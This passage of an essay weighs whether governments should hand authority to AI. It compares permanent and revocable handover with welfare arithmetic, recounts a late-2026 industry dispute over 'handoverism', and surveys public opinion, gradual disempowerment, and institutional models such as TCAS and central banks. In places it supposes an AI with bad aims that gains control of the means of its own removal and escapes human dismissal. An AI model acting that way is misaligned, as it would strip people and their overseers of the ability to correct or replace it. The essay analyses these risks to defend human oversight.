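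Voters face a similar problem with human leaders, some of whom respected the law until they controlled the army. AI is easier to check in some ways, because researchers can test thousands of copies in made-up situations and partly trace how a model reaches an answer. They can't do either with a candidate for president. Demanding certainty about an AI's aims would be unfair, since nobody has it about a politician's. But the evidence that a permanent AI government has good aims ought to be much stronger than the evidence we accept for a president, because such a government might last indefinitely without needing anyone's cooperation, while a bad president depends on other people and eventually dies.

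Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political philosophers had spent too long asking who should rule. He thought they should ask how to design institutions so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose a good AI government would add 10 units of welfare a year for 40 years and a bad one would subtract 50, compared with human government. If there is a 10 percent chance that its aims are bad, permanent handover is worth 160 units on average:

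0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 160

If people could recognize a bad system and dismiss it after two years, the average would rise to 350:

0.9 × 400 − 0.1 × 100 = 350

In an invented example where the AI has a 20 percent chance of having bad aims, handing over authority permanently loses 80 units on average, while a revocable handover still gains 300. That gain depends on people noticing the problem, and would shrink to 20 if they took 30 years to do so.

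The best argument against letting people dismiss an AI is that they may use this power badly. A demagogue could persuade voters to remove a good AI in the middle of an epidemic. Democracies already protect some institutions, such as constitutional courts and central banks, from sudden public anger. But in the example with a 10 percent risk, revocable authority would be worth 170 units even if voters dismissed every good system after 20 years, slightly more than permanent handover. It would do worse if voters dismissed good systems sooner. Making dismissal slow, for example by requiring two votes a year apart, would reduce that risk while still letting people remove a bad system.

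AI might also give authority back voluntarily. The LessWrong forum post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that this is likely enough for people not to dismantle their own decision-making institutions during a handover. Keeping those institutions is sensible, but a right to take power back gives people little protection if the AI has to agree to it.

### The dispute in late 2026

Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies, joined OpenAI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He leads its Strategic Futures team. In an October lecture at Harvard, he attacked what he calls the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the main force in society. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were Ball's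 own (Ball, 2026).

Ball thinks people in the industry accept this future because they consider it inevitable, even if they don't think it good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his main evidence against inevitability, which is that five or ten years ago, people who held this view would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. This is a fair criticism of their forecasting, but slow displacement so far doesn't show that displacement will stop. Ball conceded that if companies run by AI begin to outperform those run by people, people may have to give up "many foundational tenets of liberalism."

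Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, published her criticism in November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and what part most people's consent would play. Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people outside the labs support the idea to some degree, as does a larger share of those in core roles inside them. Nobody has surveyed the group, so these figures are one person's impression.

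On November 25, six days after Anthropic went public, Axios published Mills's report that some of the company's employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. The report cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

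Mills also cited documented remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A slide from several years ago, made public in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but it doesn't show who at the company agreed with that description.

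Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but often favors letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

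Amodei's distinction covers most of those remarks. An AI that runs an intensive care ward is performing a task, and people can still decide who pays for the ward. The economy described in the essay is harder to fit into the distinction, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he presented it as only one possibility and said the distribution could derive from human values.

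Other writers disagree about whether to believe him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an independent AI newsletter, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Parekh mentions one of them, cofounder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has publicly rejected the idea of a handover.

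The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) questions what Amodei means by democratic control in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He objects that no public voted on whether to build AI that could replace most human labor. He also points to a February podcast in which Amodei suggested that representative governments could help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave, but said he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. Asked in September whether he would give the technology to government, Amodei said he worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a company could. He suggested joint oversight by several elected governments, which might take years to arrange. Amodei has therefore publicly supported democratic control, but mostly through institutions that don't exist yet.

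Amodei's rivals also have commercial reasons for what they say. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one. Both companies compete with Anthropic and are building systems that do more and more without supervision. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

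In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole industry. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer, so they talk about democracy and hope that someone will find an answer. He believes every alternative he has seen, other than not building superintelligence, would either be worse or fail. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes that people use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and stop dangerous ones from getting ahead. Mowshowitz replies that even this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or impose one.

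His criticism applies mainly to superintelligence that nobody could restrain. A benefits agency using 2026 models has plenty of alternatives, including appeals and a person with authority to switch the system off. But if he is right, saying that people should stay in control helps little unless someone also explains how they could.

### What the public wants

Williams describes handing authority to AI as extremely unpopular with the general public, though support depends on what people are asked. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would give some of their parliament's seats to an AI system. Fifty-one percent of Europeans and 75 percent of Chinese respondents were in favor, while 60 percent of Americans and 69 percent of Britons were opposed. The answers may reflect irritation with politicians more than trust in AI, and humans would have kept the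 remaining seats.

In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 Germans to judge different ways the European Union might make a budget decision. People considered a decision by AI alone the least legitimate. When politicians and AI decided together, people rated the process and its results about as highly as when politicians decided alone, although they thought politicians alone gave citizens more of a say.

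People are more willing to give AI narrow tasks. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 70 percent of Americans said AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims. None of these surveys covered an AI government that nobody could remove from power, and opinions from 2020 or 2021 may have changed since chatbots became common. Permanent handover would still be a problem even if a large majority favored it, because the voters who approved it would be deciding for people not yet born.

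### How authority could pass without a decision

People might lose control without voting to give it up. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. If AI does most of this work, the government has less reason to care what people want, even if no AI system rebels and no politician attempts a coup.

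Competition drives companies and governments to hand decisions to AI. A company that waits for human approval loses customers to one that doesn't, and a finance ministry that takes a week to respond to a crisis falls behind one that responds in a minute. Each step looks reasonable, and a government could hand over most of its decisions without any single year looking like a handover. If it automated a tenth of its remaining human decisions every year, people would still make 35 percent of the original decisions after 10 years, but only 12 percent after 20.

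Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. Companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby against limits on automation, and voters who get their news and advice from AI may find it harder to see what is happening. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could still hold elections then, but they would have trouble judging their government.

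Some oil states show how a government behaves when it needs little from its citizens. A ruler who can live on oil money needs taxpayers less, and many such rulers have allowed their people little say. Norway is the standard counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it already had strong institutions. So a country could keep its democracy as it automates, but it would be wise to strengthen its institutions before it relies on AI.

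One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people don't have to be economically useful to have political power. Retired people produce little, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. This is some reassurance, but pensioners also benefit from living among workers who expect to retire, and a fully automated economy would have no such workers.

Others object that AI systems loyal to their users would warn people in time. Such warnings might not be enough, since AI company leaders have themselves warned about the pace of development and have not slowed down. A researcher at OpenAI who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says organizations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal.

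Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change, which would give governments longer to react. The labor market so far supports them. But people may not notice a loss that takes 20 years. The argument that AI will gradually disempower people is also hard to test, since almost any use of AI could count as a small step in that direction. Governments could make it easier to test by measuring how many decisions people still make, how often they reverse an AI system's decision, and how long an office could operate without one. Similarly, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, wants AI companies to report to the government how much of their own research and development they have automated.

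### Advice, bounded authority and revocable authority

Governments have options between refusing AI and handing it all authority. For each option, it makes sense to ask whether people could still judge the AI's decisions, take the authority back, and govern without the AI afterward.

| Arrangement | Could people judge results? | Could they withdraw the power? | Could they manage afterward? |
|---|---|---|---|
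| AI only advises | Often, if they record the advice and what followed | Yes, by ignoring it | Yes, if officials still practice deciding |
| AI decides within a technical area | Usually, if the area has a measurable target | Yes, by changing the law | Yes, if a backup exists |
| AI governs broadly until people withdraw its authority | Only partly, because many results depend on values | Only if the AI doesn't control the means of removing it | Doubtful after many years |
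| Permanent handover | Perhaps, but they could not act on the judgment | No | They would never get the chance |

People keep the most authority when AI only advises them, and they can also owe others an explanation for their decisions. But the AI may still end up making the decisions in practice. If a Cabinet has accepted all of an AI system's last 500 recommendations, nobody may remember how to prepare a decision without it. The Cabinet could guard against this by regularly having officials work through a problem before they see the system's answer.

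In aviation, machines already have authority over people in a very narrow set of decisions. When two airliners are about to collide, a system called TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew obeyed TCAS while the other followed an air traffic controller's contrary instruction. The planes collided, killing 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots must normally follow TCAS even if the controller disagrees. Giving TCAS this authority works because everyone wants the same result, a human decision would come too late, and the crew takes over again within a minute.

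Central banks are a better model for slower decisions. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates, but the government sets the inflation target, now 2 percent. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can temporarily give the bank orders, subject to Parliament's approval. An AI system could set interest rates under the same arrangement, as long as a person had to write the letter and answer Parliament's questions. The arrangement would suit Diella less well, because no single published number, like the inflation rate, shows whether a tender was run honestly.

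Limiting an AI system's authority to one area is harder when decisions in that area affect many others. A system that controlled interest rates, for example, could hold down inflation by causing a recession. A government would have to specify what the system must not sacrifice, and be ready to change those limits when it finds harm the government hadn't foreseen.

Broad authority that people can withdraw captures more of the benefits Alexander hopes for, but people must be able to withdraw it in practice as well as in law. The authority could expire every two years unless an elected parliament renewed it. The AI should not run the elections, command the police or control the computers that could shut it down. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* also recommends that AI in charge use conservative means and pursue minimal goals, leaving matters such as space expansion until it understands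 people's values better. Those limits would also leave less to undo if parliament refused to renew the AI's authority.

Britain's departure from the European Union shows how hard it can be for a government to resume work it has handed over. European institutions had negotiated trade agreements on Britain's behalf since 1973. Britain had a clear legal right to leave, and voters chose to in 2016, but the government then had very few experienced trade negotiators and had to recruit and train them. It could at least hire people who had done the job elsewhere. If every country had let AI run its benefits system for 40 years, there might be nobody anywhere who had experience running one.

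A benefits agency could prepare by keeping some caseworkers who regularly practice on closed files without AI. It would also have to rehearse switching the system off and plan which claims staff would decide first, since 50 well-practiced caseworkers could not suddenly handle 100,000 claims.
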